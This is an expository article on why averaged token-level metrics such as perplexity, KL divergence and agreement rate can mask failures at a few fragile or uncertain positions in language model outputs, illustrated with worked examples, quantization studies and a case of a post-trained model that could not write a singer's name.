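# Why averaged token-level metrics can hide failures at a few uncertain positions in language model outputs

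## What does a token-level metric measure, and what does its average report?

A large language model writes text one token, a word or piece of a word, at a time. At each position, it uses the preceding tokens to assign a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A token-level metric measures something at one position, such as the probability the model gave to the right token or how much a compressed copy of the model differs from the original. Even a short answer can have hundreds of positions, so evaluators usually report the average over a response or a test set. At most positions the next token is close to obvious, but at a few the model is almost evenly split between different continuations. The average works well for many purposes, but it can be good even when the model goes wrong at those few positions.

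### One position, worked by hand

In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) use a model with a toy vocabulary of four words to predict the word after "So long and thanks for". The network gives each word a score, called a logit: 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to each one and dividing each result by their sum. The four powers are 3.32, 2.46, 1.11 and 0.61, which add up to about 7.5, so the probability of "all" is 3.32 / 7.5, or about 0.443.

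A decoding method then picks a word using these probabilities. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable word, here "all". Sampling draws a word at random in proportion to the probabilities, so it picks "the" about one time in three. Jurafsky and Martin describe greedy text as generic and often repetitive, and sampling as the more common method in practice, usually with a temperature setting that divides the logits before the softmax. A temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" to 0.59. The decoder adds the chosen word to the text, and the model repeats the process with one more preceding token.

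Several quantities can be computed at this position from one model alone. One is the loss, which is minus the natural log of the probability the model gave to the token that comes next, measured in nats. The loss is −ln 0.443 = 0.81 if the text continues with "all", and −ln 0.081 = 2.51 if it continues with "that".

Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability, and we can compute it without knowing the right token. The formula is H = −Σ p ln p, summed over the vocabulary. The toy position has an entropy of 1.21 nats, not far below the maximum of ln 4 = 1.39 nats that four equally likely words would give. That is high for real text. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured entropy at more than a million positions while Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, answered competition mathematics problems. Just over half the positions had entropy below 0.01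 nats, and only a fifth had more than 0.672 nats.

The top-two gap is the difference between the two highest logits, 1.2 − 0.9 = 0.3. It equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so a gap of 0.3 means that "all" is 1.35 times as likely as "the". Entropy and the gap do not always move together, so using both helps distinguish confident positions (one token has nearly all the probability), ambiguous ones (the probability is spread out, but a small change would not alter which token ranks first) and fragile ones (a small change could alter which token ranks first).

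The remaining quantities compare two models. Suppose an engineer compresses the reference model to save memory, and in the changed copy, the logits for "all" and "the" shift by 0.2 in opposite directions. This shift is hypothetical, but the values in the reference column come from the textbook.

| Next token | Reference logit | Reference probability | Changed logit | Changed probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
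| all | 1.2 | 0.443 | 1.0 | 0.366 |
| the | 0.9 | 0.328 | 1.1 | 0.404 |
| your | 0.1 | 0.148 | 0.1 | 0.149 |
| that | −0.5 | 0.081 | −0.5 | 0.082 |

In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, Felicio (2026) sets out the three standard comparisons. Here, p denotes the reference probabilities and q the changed ones.

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ p ln(p/q), weights each log ratio by p, the reference model's probability for that token. Here the four terms sum to 0.085 − 0.068 − 0.001 − 0.001 = 0.015 nats. KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and it has no upper limit.

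Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' token probabilities, ½ Σ |p − q|. Here it is ½ (0.077 + 0.076 + 0.001 + 0.001), or about 0.078. If both models sampled their next token, with the two random draws coordinated to agree as often as possible, they would disagree about 7.8% of the time.

The flip is a yes-or-no measure of whether the top token changed. Here it changed from "all" to "the", so greedy decoding produces a different token at this position, even though both divergences are small. The change matters much less under sampling, because "the" already came up a third of the time. None of the three comparisons uses the right answer, so all three values would be the same if "the" were the better word.

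### From positions to a single number

Cross-entropy is the plain average of the losses. If the reference model gave the successive words "long", "and", "thanks", "for" and "all" probabilities of 0.20, 0.90, 0.80, 0.95 and 0.443 (the first four are invented), the losses would be 1.61, 0.11, 0.22, 0.05 and 0.81, and the cross-entropy would be 2.80 / 5 = 0.56 nats. Perplexity is the exponential of cross-entropy, here *e*^0.56 = 1.75, roughly as if the model were choosing among 1.75 equally likely tokens each time. Jurafsky and Martin explain that the probability of a whole text shrinks with every token added, so without dividing by the length, a long text would always look worse than a short one.

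Comparison metrics are averaged in the same way. If the compressed copy matches the reference exactly at the first four positions and differs only at the last, the mean KL divergence is 0.015 / 5 = 0.003 nats and the mean total variation is 0.016. The flip rate is 1/5 = 20%, and the agreement rate is 80%.

Mean confidence has more than one definition. The simplest, which *Symbolic or Numerical?* (2025) applies to models solving physics problems, is the average probability of each token the model wrote. If the model had written those five words itself, its mean confidence would be 66%. *Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead takes minus the average log probability of the k most likely tokens at each position, then averages the result over the response. A high value means high confidence, because when one token is much more likely than the rest, the others have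 tiny probabilities and therefore large negative logarithms. With k = 4, the toy position scores 1.59, while a position with four equally likely words scores 1.39.

In the five-word example, which uses invented numbers, the first word supplies 57% of the total loss. Loss is similarly uneven in real text. In *When Mean CE Fails*, Guo, Dennis and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on simple children's stories and found a mean loss of 1.442 nats, more than double the median of 0.609. One position in twenty had a loss above 5.57. Entropy is at least as uneven. In *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026), the 60% of tokens with the lowest entropy contribute almost nothing to the total entropy. Because an average is a total divided by a count, it doesn't show how much each position contributed.

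### What people use the averages for

The oldest use is to judge a model against text that somebody else wrote. Guo and colleagues call mean cross-entropy the standard validation metric for language models, and recent practice bears them out. *The COUNT* (2026), for example, reports it across 11 sources that include web pages, books, code, Reddit and Wikipedia. Differences that look trivial can be large in practice. In *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (2026), a model with 180 million parameters reaches a validation loss of 3.13 and one with 650 million reaches 2.79. The gap is only 0.34 nats, though the larger model is substantially more capable. (In perplexity, it is the difference between about 23 and 16.)

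A second group of users has a model they trust and wants to know whether a changed version is close to it. The change is usually quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits so that it fits on cheaper hardware. Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, point out that the community has published hundreds of compressed versions of a single model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Running a full set of benchmarks on every version takes a lot of compute, so people compare KL divergence or perplexity instead.

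*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) separates capability metrics, such as accuracy and perplexity, from distance metrics, such as KL divergence. (It uses "flip" for an answer that changes between right and wrong, not for a changed top token.) Distance metrics don't show whether the copy got better or worse. Across 28 compressed versions of the Qwen model, Nikolić and colleagues found that larger KL divergence went with lower benchmark scores (rank correlation −0.72). Among the 17 versions closest to the original, which are the ones a careful user would be choosing between, the correlation was 0.00. Within that group, KL divergence still tracked how many answers changed between right and wrong, but it did not predict which versions scored higher.

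The newest use of these averages is to estimate whether a single response is likely to be right. There is no correct text to score against, so the estimate relies on the model's own probabilities. Fu and colleagues generated 4,096 attempts at each of 30 competition problems and found that correct attempts tended to have higher average confidence than incorrect ones. A system can therefore give more confident attempts more weight in a vote on the final answer. However, Fu and colleagues warn that averaging over a whole attempt can mask a breakdown at one step.

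### Fixed text and free generation

Most of these averages come from scoring a model on fixed text, also called teacher forcing. The evaluator supplies a finished text and computes the model's distribution at every position given the text's preceding tokens, even where the model would have written something else. Two models being compared therefore see the same preceding tokens. Felicio used either natural text or answers that each reference model generated greedily, and scored every compressed copy on the same sequence. In the toy example, the evaluator records that the copy prefers "the", then scores the next position with "all" in the text.

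In free generation, the copy's "the" is not replaced with "all", so the copy must continue from "So long and thanks for the", a context the reference model was never given. The two texts may later converge again or diverge permanently. The tenth token of one no longer corresponds to the tenth token of the other, so comparing them position by position is not meaningful. Users see only free generation, but Felicio says that statistics from fixed text do not show how changed choices compound once each model continues from its own output.

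### Why average at all

Cost is one reason. Scoring a fixed text takes a single pass with no writing, no grading and no test questions.

Noise is probably the bigger reason to prefer likelihood metrics to benchmark accuracy. A benchmark question is scored only as right or wrong, while a page of text gives hundreds of measurements on a continuous scale. *The COUNT* prefers likelihood metrics for comparing small models for this reason, and *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) reports that accuracy on individual tasks varies considerably from one saved checkpoint to the next, while likelihood gives smoother trends. *Signal and Noise* (2025) tested the idea directly by replacing each benchmark's usual score with the likelihood of the correct answer. On 90% of benchmarks, this made small experiments better guides to decisions at a larger scale.

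Averages can also be compared across models, but per-token losses are not comparable when the models split the same sentence into different numbers of tokens. The usual solution is to report bits per byte, which *Byte Language Models* (2026) calculates by multiplying the cross-entropy by the number of tokens, dividing by the number of bytes, and dividing by ln 2 to convert nats to bits. The five words above have a total loss of 2.80 nats, or 4.04 bits. They take up 24 bytes including spaces, so the result is 0.17 bits per byte however a tokenizer splits them.

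These are good reasons to use averages, but an average can hide large changes at a few positions. llama.cpp is a widely used program that runs language models on ordinary computers, and *Perplexity*, the documentation for part of it, gives an example. Its developers compressed Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, from about 15 GiB to 4.6 GiB and scored both versions on Wikipedia text. Perplexity rose by under 3%. The probability of the correct token fell by 0.6 percentage points on average and by 0.02 points at the median position. But it fell by 56 points or more at the worst 0.1% of positions, and rose by at least 27 points at the best 0.1%. The most likely token changed at 8.1% of positions.

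Perhaps none of the bad positions mattered. A lost synonym and a lost minus sign can add the same number of nats to the metric, but only the lost minus sign ruins a calculation. We therefore need to know what can go wrong at a few positions without moving the average, and how to detect it.

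## How can a good average hide a serious failure?

An average over a response is also a weighted average over groups of positions. However we sort the positions into groups,

overall mean = Σ (share of positions in the group) × (mean within the group).

If a group containing a fraction *w* of the positions gets worse and nothing else changes, the overall mean changes by *w* times the group's change. A change of *D* in the mean could therefore come from a change of *D*/*w* in the group. For a group with 2% of the positions, a change of half a percentage point in the mean could come from a change of 25 percentage points in the group.

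The damage can also be larger than *D*/*w* when improvements elsewhere offset it. If a changed model gains half a point at 98% of positions and loses 24.5 points at the other 2%, its average does not change.

### Ten changed choices in a thousand

Suppose a model's response has 1,000 tokens, with 900 confident positions, 80 ambiguous ones and 20 fragile ones (the proportions are invented). Compressing the model changes the top-ranked token at half of the fragile positions and nowhere else.

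| Positions | Number | Flips | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 900 | 0 | 100% |
| Ambiguous | 80 | 0 | 100% |
| Fragile | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| All | 1,000 | 10 | 99% |

Agreement would be 99%, a figure most engineers would be happy with, whether all ten flips were at uncertain positions or all were at confident ones. Flips at confident positions would be much more alarming, because compression would have had to overturn a large lead each time. Only flip rates measured separately by top-two gap can tell these cases apart.

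Mean KL divergence would give even less warning. The flip from "all" to "the" in the four-word example came with a divergence of 0.015 nats. If all 20 fragile positions had that divergence and the rest had none, the mean would be 0.0003 nats.

The ten flips may still be harmless, but a good average can't rule harm out.

Li, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, found the same averaging effect in training loss. They gave about 500,000 mathematics problems to two open models, DeepSeek-R1-0528 and gpt-oss-120b, kept only solutions with correct answers, and trained four smaller models on each set. Training loss settled at 0.2 to 0.3 nats on the DeepSeek solutions and about 0.6 on the gpt-oss ones. But the average losses after training on words that steer the reasoning, such as "Perhaps", "Another", "Thus" and "Check", were fairly close,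 at 1.533 and 1.784. The DeepSeek solutions contain more routine tokens, such as simple calculations, which the trained models predict almost perfectly. Li and colleagues call this a dilution effect. As a rough check, if the routine tokens had zero loss, tokens with those high losses would have to make up about 16% of the DeepSeek text and 34% of the gpt-oss text to produce the overall averages.

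Despite the lower loss, all four models had lower average scores on five mathematics benchmarks after training on the DeepSeek solutions. Llama3.1-8B, for example, averaged 29.5% instead of 50.5%. Dilution explains why the loss didn't reveal this problem, but not why the models did worse. Li and colleagues attribute the lower scores to solutions that keep jumping to new ideas without working any of them out. When they removed the solutions that did this most, scores rose.

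### Which group should we look at?

The identity holds for any grouping, so we can't use it to decide which grouping matters. In *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024) chose a grouping to match one ability, using information from far back in a long text. They computed each token's log probability twice, once with all the preceding text and once with only a short stretch of it. If the full text raised the log probability by more than 2, making the token at least 7.4 times as likely, they treated the token as a candidate key token. They then dropped candidates that were hard to predict even with the full text.

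Fewer than 10% of tokens in a collection of government reports gained that much from the long context. Across a range of models, perplexity over all tokens had almost no correlation with scores on LongBench, a set of long-text tasks. Perplexity on the key tokens alone had a correlation of −0.96, so models that predicted those tokens better also scored better. A task where the model must look up a number in a long list shows why, since most of the answer repeats the wording of the question and only the number requires the lookup.

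Key-token perplexity is not always the better metric. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) tested it on written-out reasoning with Gemma-3 4B, an open model from Google. Two versions of it had rank correlations of 0.60 and 0.62, while ordinary perplexity had 0.82. These texts were so short that the long-context correction had little to correct. The metric can also do worse if it discards 90% of the positions and keeps the wrong 10%.

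### Longer texts dilute a single failure

A group can be as small as one position, which makes up a smaller share of the text as the text grows. Suppose the KL divergence is 3 nats at one position and 0.001 nats at all the others. Three nats is a severe change. It would occur if the reference model were certain of a token and the changed model gave that token a probability of 5%.

Over 1,000 tokens, the mean is (3 + 999 × 0.001) / 1,000, or about 0.004 nats. Over 10,000 tokens it is 0.0013, barely above the 0.001 we would see with no failure. The failure is just as bad in the longer text, but it is averaged with more unaffected tokens.

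Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) proved in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* that this dilution can be complete. They studied the task of copying a string of zeros and ones. Their proof covers a wide class of transformers, the design behind most language models, and assumes greedy decoding. It builds on an earlier result that a model's output probabilities are almost the same for two long prompts of this kind when the difference between the prompts is small enough.

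Suppose the model copies a string of zeros perfectly at any length. Now change the last zero to a one. If the string is long enough, the model gives nearly the same probabilities as before, so it writes a zero at the end and the copy is wrong. The loss at that last position may be very large, but the average divides it by the length of the string. Loss has no upper limit in principle, so one very bad position could still raise the average noticeably. The proof therefore assumes that computed probabilities never fall below some small floor. With a floor of one in a million, the largest possible loss is 13.8 nats, which adds only 0.0014 to the average over 10,000 tokens. As the length grows, the average loss on the wrongly copied string approaches zero.

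Veličković and colleagues saw the same pattern in a small transformer trained on copying and, with more noise, in Gemma 3 4B. As the strings got longer, the average losses on the two strings drew closer, while the probability of copying the second string correctly collapsed. The model assigns a probability close to 1 to the final zero when it makes these errors, so length can dilute a failure even at a position that is neither fragile nor ambiguous.

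### From token errors to broken responses

Users care whether the whole response works. If errors are independent, concentrated errors are almost exactly as bad for whole responses as scattered ones.

If each of 1,000 tokens has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, the chance that none is wrong is 0.999^1000, or 37%. If errors can instead occur only at 20 hard positions, each with a 5% error rate, the chance is 0.95^20, or 36%. Both cases average one error per response, and when errors are rare and independent, that average nearly determines the chance of a response with no errors.

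The two models' chances of producing a clean response diverge as responses get longer. At 10,000 tokens, the model with uniform errors produces a clean response about once in 22,000 attempts. If the other model's responses still contain only 20 hard positions, its chance of producing a clean one remains 36%.

This difference is at the centre of an old argument about whether language models can write long texts at all. The pessimistic case is that a per-token error rate *e* gives a chance of (1 − *e*)^*n* of getting *n* tokens right, which falls exponentially towards zero. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, reply that tokens don't all carry the same risk. Their two-rate model is

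P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n − k),

where *k* is the number of key tokens, e_key is the error rate at those tokens and e_non is the much lower rate everywhere else. They take "key" to mean dependent on distant context or general knowledge, and they base their estimate of how many there are mainly on the measurements by Fang and colleagues. A key token in this sense need not be one the model is unsure about.

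The chance of a response with no errors then depends on how *k* grows with the length of the text. Arbuzov and colleagues consider three possibilities: *k* grows with the logarithm of the length, with a fractional power such as the square root, or only up to a fixed ceiling. The table shows this chance for each possibility, using the example of 20 hard positions with a 5% error rate and assuming no errors elsewhere. It also includes growth in proportion to length for comparison.

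| Growth in the number of hard positions | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to length | 36% | 0.004% | practically 0 |
| With the square root of length | 36% | 4% | 0.004% |
| With the logarithm of length | 36% | 25% | 18% |
| None | 36% | 36% | 36% |

The evidence that *k*, the number of key tokens, grows slowly is indirect. Arbuzov and colleagues cite a system that discards 99% of the stored context and loses less than 1.5% in accuracy, which would be hard to explain if every token mattered. But they also describe the share of key tokens as "small and stable", which is hard to reconcile with the rest of their argument. If the share is stable, *k* grows in proportion to length, and the decay is exponential again, only slower.

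Errors at easy positions, the second factor in the formula, also add up as a response gets longer. If e_non is just 0.01%, a response with 20 hard positions has a 33% chance of being error-free at 1,000 tokens but only a 13% chance at 10,000. Arbuzov and colleagues assume that e_non approaches zero as context builds up, which is plausible, but for reliability to level off, e_non must fall at least as fast as the text grows. They acknowledge that nobody has measured *k* and the two error rates together on a single benchmark, so the model is a reasonable way to organise the question but not yet a fitted law.

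A follow-up, Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues (2026), in *The Architecture of Errors*, divides the key tokens again. A fraction β of them are hard, and the rest are nearly as safe as ordinary tokens:

P(correct) = (1 − e_hard)^(βk) × (1 − e_easy)^((1 − β)k) × (1 − e_non)^(n − k).

If the 1,000-token response had 100 key tokens and β were 20%, there would again be 20 hard positions. The rates here are conditional, so e_hard is the chance of failing at a hard decision when all the earlier decisions were right, and we don't need to assume that errors are independent. But the paper gives no empirical range for β, and catalogues of model failures don't fill the gap because they record what kind of error occurred, not how many key decisions were hard in the first place. Reliability also remains a problem, by the paper's own account, wherever the number of hard decisions grows with the task, as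 in long chains of reasoning or long jobs for AI agents.

Errors can also be concentrated in particular responses. Suppose that half of all prompts are easy enough to cause no errors, and the other half have a 10% error rate at each of 20 hard positions. The average rate at hard positions is still 5%, but 56% of responses are error-free, compared with 36% if every prompt had the same 5% rate. With the same per-token error rate, 1,000 errors among 1,000 responses could all fall in one response or affect every one. An average can therefore make the typical response look worse than it is, or the worst response look better, so the evaluator also has to count how many responses contain errors.

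### A model that could not write a name

In spring 2026, Chinese users noticed that models in the M2 series from the AI company MiniMax could not write the name of Ma Jiaqi (马嘉祺), the leader of the pop group Teens in Times. The models could answer questions about him, including which group he belonged to and when he made his debut. MiniMax published its investigation on 26 May under the title *Why Can't the MiniMax LLM Say "Ma Jiaqi"?*

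The tokenizer treats his given name, 嘉祺, as one token. The pretrained model could produce it, but the failure appeared after post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Fewer than five post-training samples contained the token.

A language model has an input vector for reading each token and an output vector for computing the token's logit when generating text. The input vector for 嘉祺 had barely changed, which fits with the model still understanding the name, but its output vector had changed more than almost any other in the vocabulary.

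Han, Song and Park (2026) offer an explanation for this kind of drift in *A Deafening Silence*. At every position, training raises the logit of the token that comes next and slightly lowers all the others, so it only pushes down tokens that never come next in the new data. These pushes are tiny, but Adam, a widely used training algorithm, scales each update relative to their usual size, so small, consistent pushes produce full-sized steps. They tested this on models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, mostly by training them on Korean text while holding one set of weights fixed at a time. In five of six settings, fixing the output weights that received the smallest pushes prevented 31% to 51% of the forgetting. Fixing the corresponding input weights made almost no difference.

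The share *w* matters here as well. Han and colleagues measured the percentage of positions in the old text that required tokens rare in the new data. For one model with 410 million parameters, it was 34% when the new data was mathematics and 63% when it was Korean. The average loss on old text rose by 0.04 nats with mathematics and 0.66 nats with Korean. An ordinary average shows the damage clearly when most positions in the old text require tokens that are rare in the new data.

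One singer's name, by contrast, may be needed so rarely that failing to produce it barely changes the average. If a token is correct once in a million positions and its loss there rises by 20 nats, the mean loss rises by 0.00002 nats. MiniMax says that most of the model's capabilities did not degrade, but it gives no average loss, perplexity or benchmark score from before and after post-training, so we can't check how the usual averages behaved. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) reports a strong score of 94.2 on the AIME 2026 mathematics competition for the M2.7 version, but this doesn't settle the question, because a mathematics competition rarely requires the names of pop singers.

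The only average MiniMax reports is the mean cosine similarity between each token's output vector before and after post-training, where 1 means the direction hasn't changed. The mean over the whole vocabulary was 0.9837, which looks healthy, but the minimum was 0.329 and 4.9% of tokens were below 0.95. Among Japanese tokens, the mean was 0.9502 and 29.7% were below 0.95. Because Japanese tokens make up only 4.4% of the vocabulary, the overall mean would have been just 0.0015 higher, at 0.9852, if their mean had matched that of the other tokens.

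The effect on users was much larger. When MiniMax asked in Japanese when people give New Year's money, 47 of 100 responses contained Russian characters. The repair needed only about 500 artificial conversations, in which the model had to repeat shuffled lists of tokens so that every token in the vocabulary came up at least 20 times. After MiniMax added these to the post-training data, the count fell from 47 to 1, and the model could write Ma Jiaqi's name. The number of Korean responses containing Chinese characters fell only from 49 to 38 in 100, and MiniMax suspects that mixed-language training data caused most of those.

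This failure was clearly concentrated in a small group of tokens, but the group was defined by token type, not level of uncertainty. MiniMax gives no entropies or top-two gaps for the positions that failed, but at least some of them should have been easy to predict. Asked to repeat the word 地税 ("land tax") three times, the post-trained model wrote 地利 ("advantage") three times, although the right word was in the prompt. A model without this fault would be close to certain at such a position, so checking only the reference model's fragile positions would probably have missed the problem. Counting how often each token appeared in the post-training data would have revealed it.

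## What makes a position confident, ambiguous or fragile?

To tell confident, ambiguous and fragile positions apart, we need to compare the gap between the top two tokens with the largest shift in that gap that the change under study can cause. At a fragile position, the gap is smaller than this shift, so another token could become the most likely. At an ambiguous position, several tokens share the probability, but the gap is still larger than the shift. At a confident position, one token has nearly all the probability, and the gap is far larger than the shift.

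These are working definitions. The field has no standard cutoffs, and researchers use the same words for different things. Felicio calls a position fragile when its gap is below 1 nat. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, call it fragile when the gap is below the numerical noise they measured, which was 0.047 in one setup. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Cliff Tokens*, sort positions by entropy instead and call them "deterministic" or "uncertain". The meaning of "logit gap" also varies. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, mostly use it for the top token's lead over the twentieth most likely token, not the second.

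How widely probability is spread across possible next tokens depends only on the reference model and the preceding text. Fragility also depends on a disturbance, such as compression, so a position that is ambiguous but not fragile under mild compression can become fragile under severe compression.

### When does the top token change?

Call the logit of the reference model's top token z₁ and the logit of some rival zⱼ. The changed model shifts them by d₁ and dⱼ. The rival overtakes the leader when zⱼ + dⱼ > z₁ + d₁, which we can rearrange as

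dⱼ − d₁ > z₁ − zⱼ.

The left side is what the rival gains on the leader, and the right side is the rival's original gap. Barring exact ties, the top token changes if and only if some rival gains more than its gap. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, use this condition to explain why the same model can answer the same prompt differently in two number formats. Only relative movement matters, so raising every logit by 5 would leave the top token the same. In the four-word example, "the" trailed "all" by 0.3 and gained 0.4 on it, so the top token changed.

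Suppose a change can move each logit by up to 0.05 in either direction. The top token's logit can fall by 0.05 while another token's rises by 0.05, so the gap between them can shrink by 0.1. If the two leading tokens have probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, the gap is ln(0.51/0.49) = 0.04 and a flip is possible. If their probabilities are 0.45 and 0.40, the gap is 0.118 and no flip is possible.

A flip can be possible but unlikely. If the two logits move independently and every shift within the range is equally likely, the 0.51/0.49 position flips 18% of the time. Even a position with a gap of almost zero would flip only half the time, because half of the shifts favour the leader. Real compression also seems to move the gap in each direction about equally often. At positions with a gap below 1 nat, Felicio found that the gap moved in the rival's favour 50.4% of the time in the median test.

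The new top token isn't always the old runner-up. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.30, 0.29 and 0.28, the third token's logit is 0.069 below the first's. If the first two logits fall by 0.04 and the third rises by 0.04, the third gains 0.08 on both and becomes the largest. This is fairly uncommon under mild compression. In Felicio's tests, swaps between the top two tokens made up a median of 87% of flips. The top-two gap is still enough to show that a position is safe, provided that the same limit applies to the change in every logit, because if the runner-up can't overtake the top token, lower-ranked tokens can't either.

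Felicio also proves a version of the condition in terms of probabilities, in which a flip requires a total variation of at least half the leader's lead. In the four-word example the lead was 0.115, so a flip needed at least 0.058, and the actual total variation was 0.078. Meeting this threshold doesn't guarantee a flip, because probability can move among the lower-ranked tokens without changing which token leads.

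### The same positions sorted three ways

The table adds two more positions to the pair above. At one, a single token has almost all the probability. At the other, the most likely token has a probability of only 0.20, but the next has 0.02 and 78 others have 0.01 each.

| Probabilities | Top probability | Entropy (nats) | Top-two gap | Kind, if each logit can move by 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999, 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.008 | 6.91 | Confident |
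| 0.51, 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.04 | Fragile |
| 0.45, 0.40, fifteen at 0.01 | 0.45 | 1.42 | 0.118 | Ambiguous |
| 0.20, 0.02, seventy-eight at 0.01 | 0.20 | 3.99 | 2.30 | Ambiguous |

The last position is the most uncertain of the four by top probability or entropy, but the second safest by the top-two gap, after the near-certain one. To change its top token, the top two tokens would each have to move by 1.15 in opposite directions, which is 23 times the assumed limit.

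"Safe" here refers only to which token ranks first. A model that samples at the last position will choose a token other than the top one four times out of five, even without any disturbance. Such choices are much rarer over a whole response because most positions are confident. Ko and colleagues sampled mathematics solutions from seven small open models with the developers' recommended settings, and between 2.5% and 4.8% of the tokens were not the top-ranked one.

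Entropy and the gap are not completely independent, though. When the top two tokens are nearly tied, neither can have much more than half the probability, so the entropy can't be very low. For any given gap, entropy is lowest when these two tokens share all the probability. In that case, a gap of 0.4 means a split of about 60/40 and an entropy of 0.67 nats. Any position with a smaller gap has higher entropy. A position with low entropy therefore can't be fragile under a small disturbance, but one with high entropy may or may not be.

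### Fragile to what?

A disturbance can arise even if nobody changes the model. Servers usually process several prompts together in a batch, and the batch size can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Because the hardware rounds as it goes, a different order gives slightly different logits. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty ran a small Qwen model on the same text alone and in a batch of 32, and measured how much the top-two gap changed at 32,640 positions.

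The size of the movements depended heavily on the number format. In 32-bit arithmetic, 99.9% of them were no larger than about 0.00006. The corresponding limit was 0.047 in float16 and 0.375 in bfloat16, two common 16-bit formats. The bfloat16 limit is exactly 8 (2³) times the float16 limit, matching bfloat16's three fewer bits of precision. By this standard, the 0.51/0.49 position is fragile in both 16-bit formats but not in 32-bit, and the 0.45/0.40 position is fragile only in bfloat16.

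The length of the text can also affect whether a position appears fragile. With a related model in bfloat16, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that a batch of 32 changed 55% of the gaps in texts of 256 tokens and none in texts of 512, probably because the software happened to add in the same order at the longer length. They tested this on only one type of graphics processor, so the result at 512 tokens may not hold on others. Still, anyone who had tested only at that length would have concluded that no position was fragile.

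At the other extreme, when Felicio stored models' weights in 2 bits, 94% to 100% of top tokens changed, so a disturbance that large can change the top token at almost any position.

Rounding also limits how precisely we can measure a small gap. Felicio notes that bfloat16 logits fall on a grid with steps of 0.0625 to 0.25, so a true gap of 0.04 appears as either zero or at least one full step. In the median test, 1.16% of positions had an exact tie for first place. An evaluator studying fragile positions should therefore compute the final logits in 32-bit, as Felicio did for the analyses of small gaps.

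### Where researchers draw the line

The cutoffs in use give very different answers for the four positions above.

| Used by | Cutoff | Positions it picks out |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Entropy above 0.672 nats | 0.51/0.49, 0.45/0.40 and 0.20/0.02 |
| Ko and colleagues | Entropy of at least 0.056 nats | 0.51/0.49, 0.45/0.40 and 0.20/0.02 |
| Felicio | Gap below 1 nat | 0.51/0.49 and 0.45/0.40 |
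| Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, bfloat16 | Gap below 0.375 | 0.51/0.49 and 0.45/0.40 |
| Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, float16 | Gap below 0.047 | 0.51/0.49 |
| Du and colleagues | Gap below 0.001 | None |

The 0.672 cutoff is a percentile. Wang and colleagues chose it to isolate the most uncertain fifth of positions, first to vary the sampling temperature there and then to train on those positions alone. They also tried training on the top 10% and the top 50%, but 20% worked best. The value of a percentile depends on the model and the kind of text, so 0.672 may pick out far more or far less than a fifth of another model's positions. Recalculating the cutoff for each model would always pick out a fifth, however sure the model is. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (Pathak, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has the same problem within a single response, because it measures confidence from the least probable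 10% of the response's tokens, and even a very confident response has a least probable 10%.

Ko and colleagues study "cliff" tokens, after which the model's success probability drops sharply. To separate the cliffs that the model was almost certain to write from the rest, they used an entropy cutoff of 0.056 nats, the lowest entropy possible at a position with a top probability of 0.99. Any position below this cutoff must have a top probability above 0.99, whatever the size of the vocabulary, and therefore a gap above ln 99 ≈ 4.6. Such a position is comfortably confident under any of the numerical noise described above.

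The cutoff is less informative about positions above it. A position can be above the cutoff even when one token has 99.5% of the probability. If a thousand others share the remaining 0.5% equally, the entropy is 0.066 nats. A 0.95/0.05 split is also above the cutoff, at 0.20 nats, although the first token is 19 times as likely as the second. Between 64% and 78% of all tokens fell below the cutoff, depending on the model. Ko and colleagues also tried cutoffs corresponding to top probabilities of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.999. For Qwen3-8B, the share of tokens below the cutoff fell from 78% at 0.90 to 62% at 0.999, but their main conclusions about cliffs barely changed.

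Felicio's cutoff of 1 nat counts a position as fragile when the most likely token is less than 2.7 times as likely as the second most likely. The argument for this round number is that the exact value hardly matters. Ranking 54 combinations of model and text by their share of fragile positions gave almost the same order with cutoffs of 0.5, 1 and 2 nats (rank correlation 0.998). The choice of cutoff therefore matters little when comparing whole test sets, but it can change how an individual position is classified, since a gap of 1.5 nats is fragile under a cutoff of 2 but not under a cutoff of 1.

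Only Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty set the cutoff from the measured size of the disturbance. They count a position as fragile if its gap is below the 99.9th percentile of the movements they recorded. They also trained models to widen small gaps, aiming for twice that percentile, reasoning that the top token might fall by that amount while the runner-up rises by it. This seems to count the same thing twice, because they measured the movement of the gap, which already includes both tokens. Some extra room is still sensible, since the largest movement in another float16 run was 0.086, nearly double the percentile of 0.047. They also report that training was most efficient at the doubled value.

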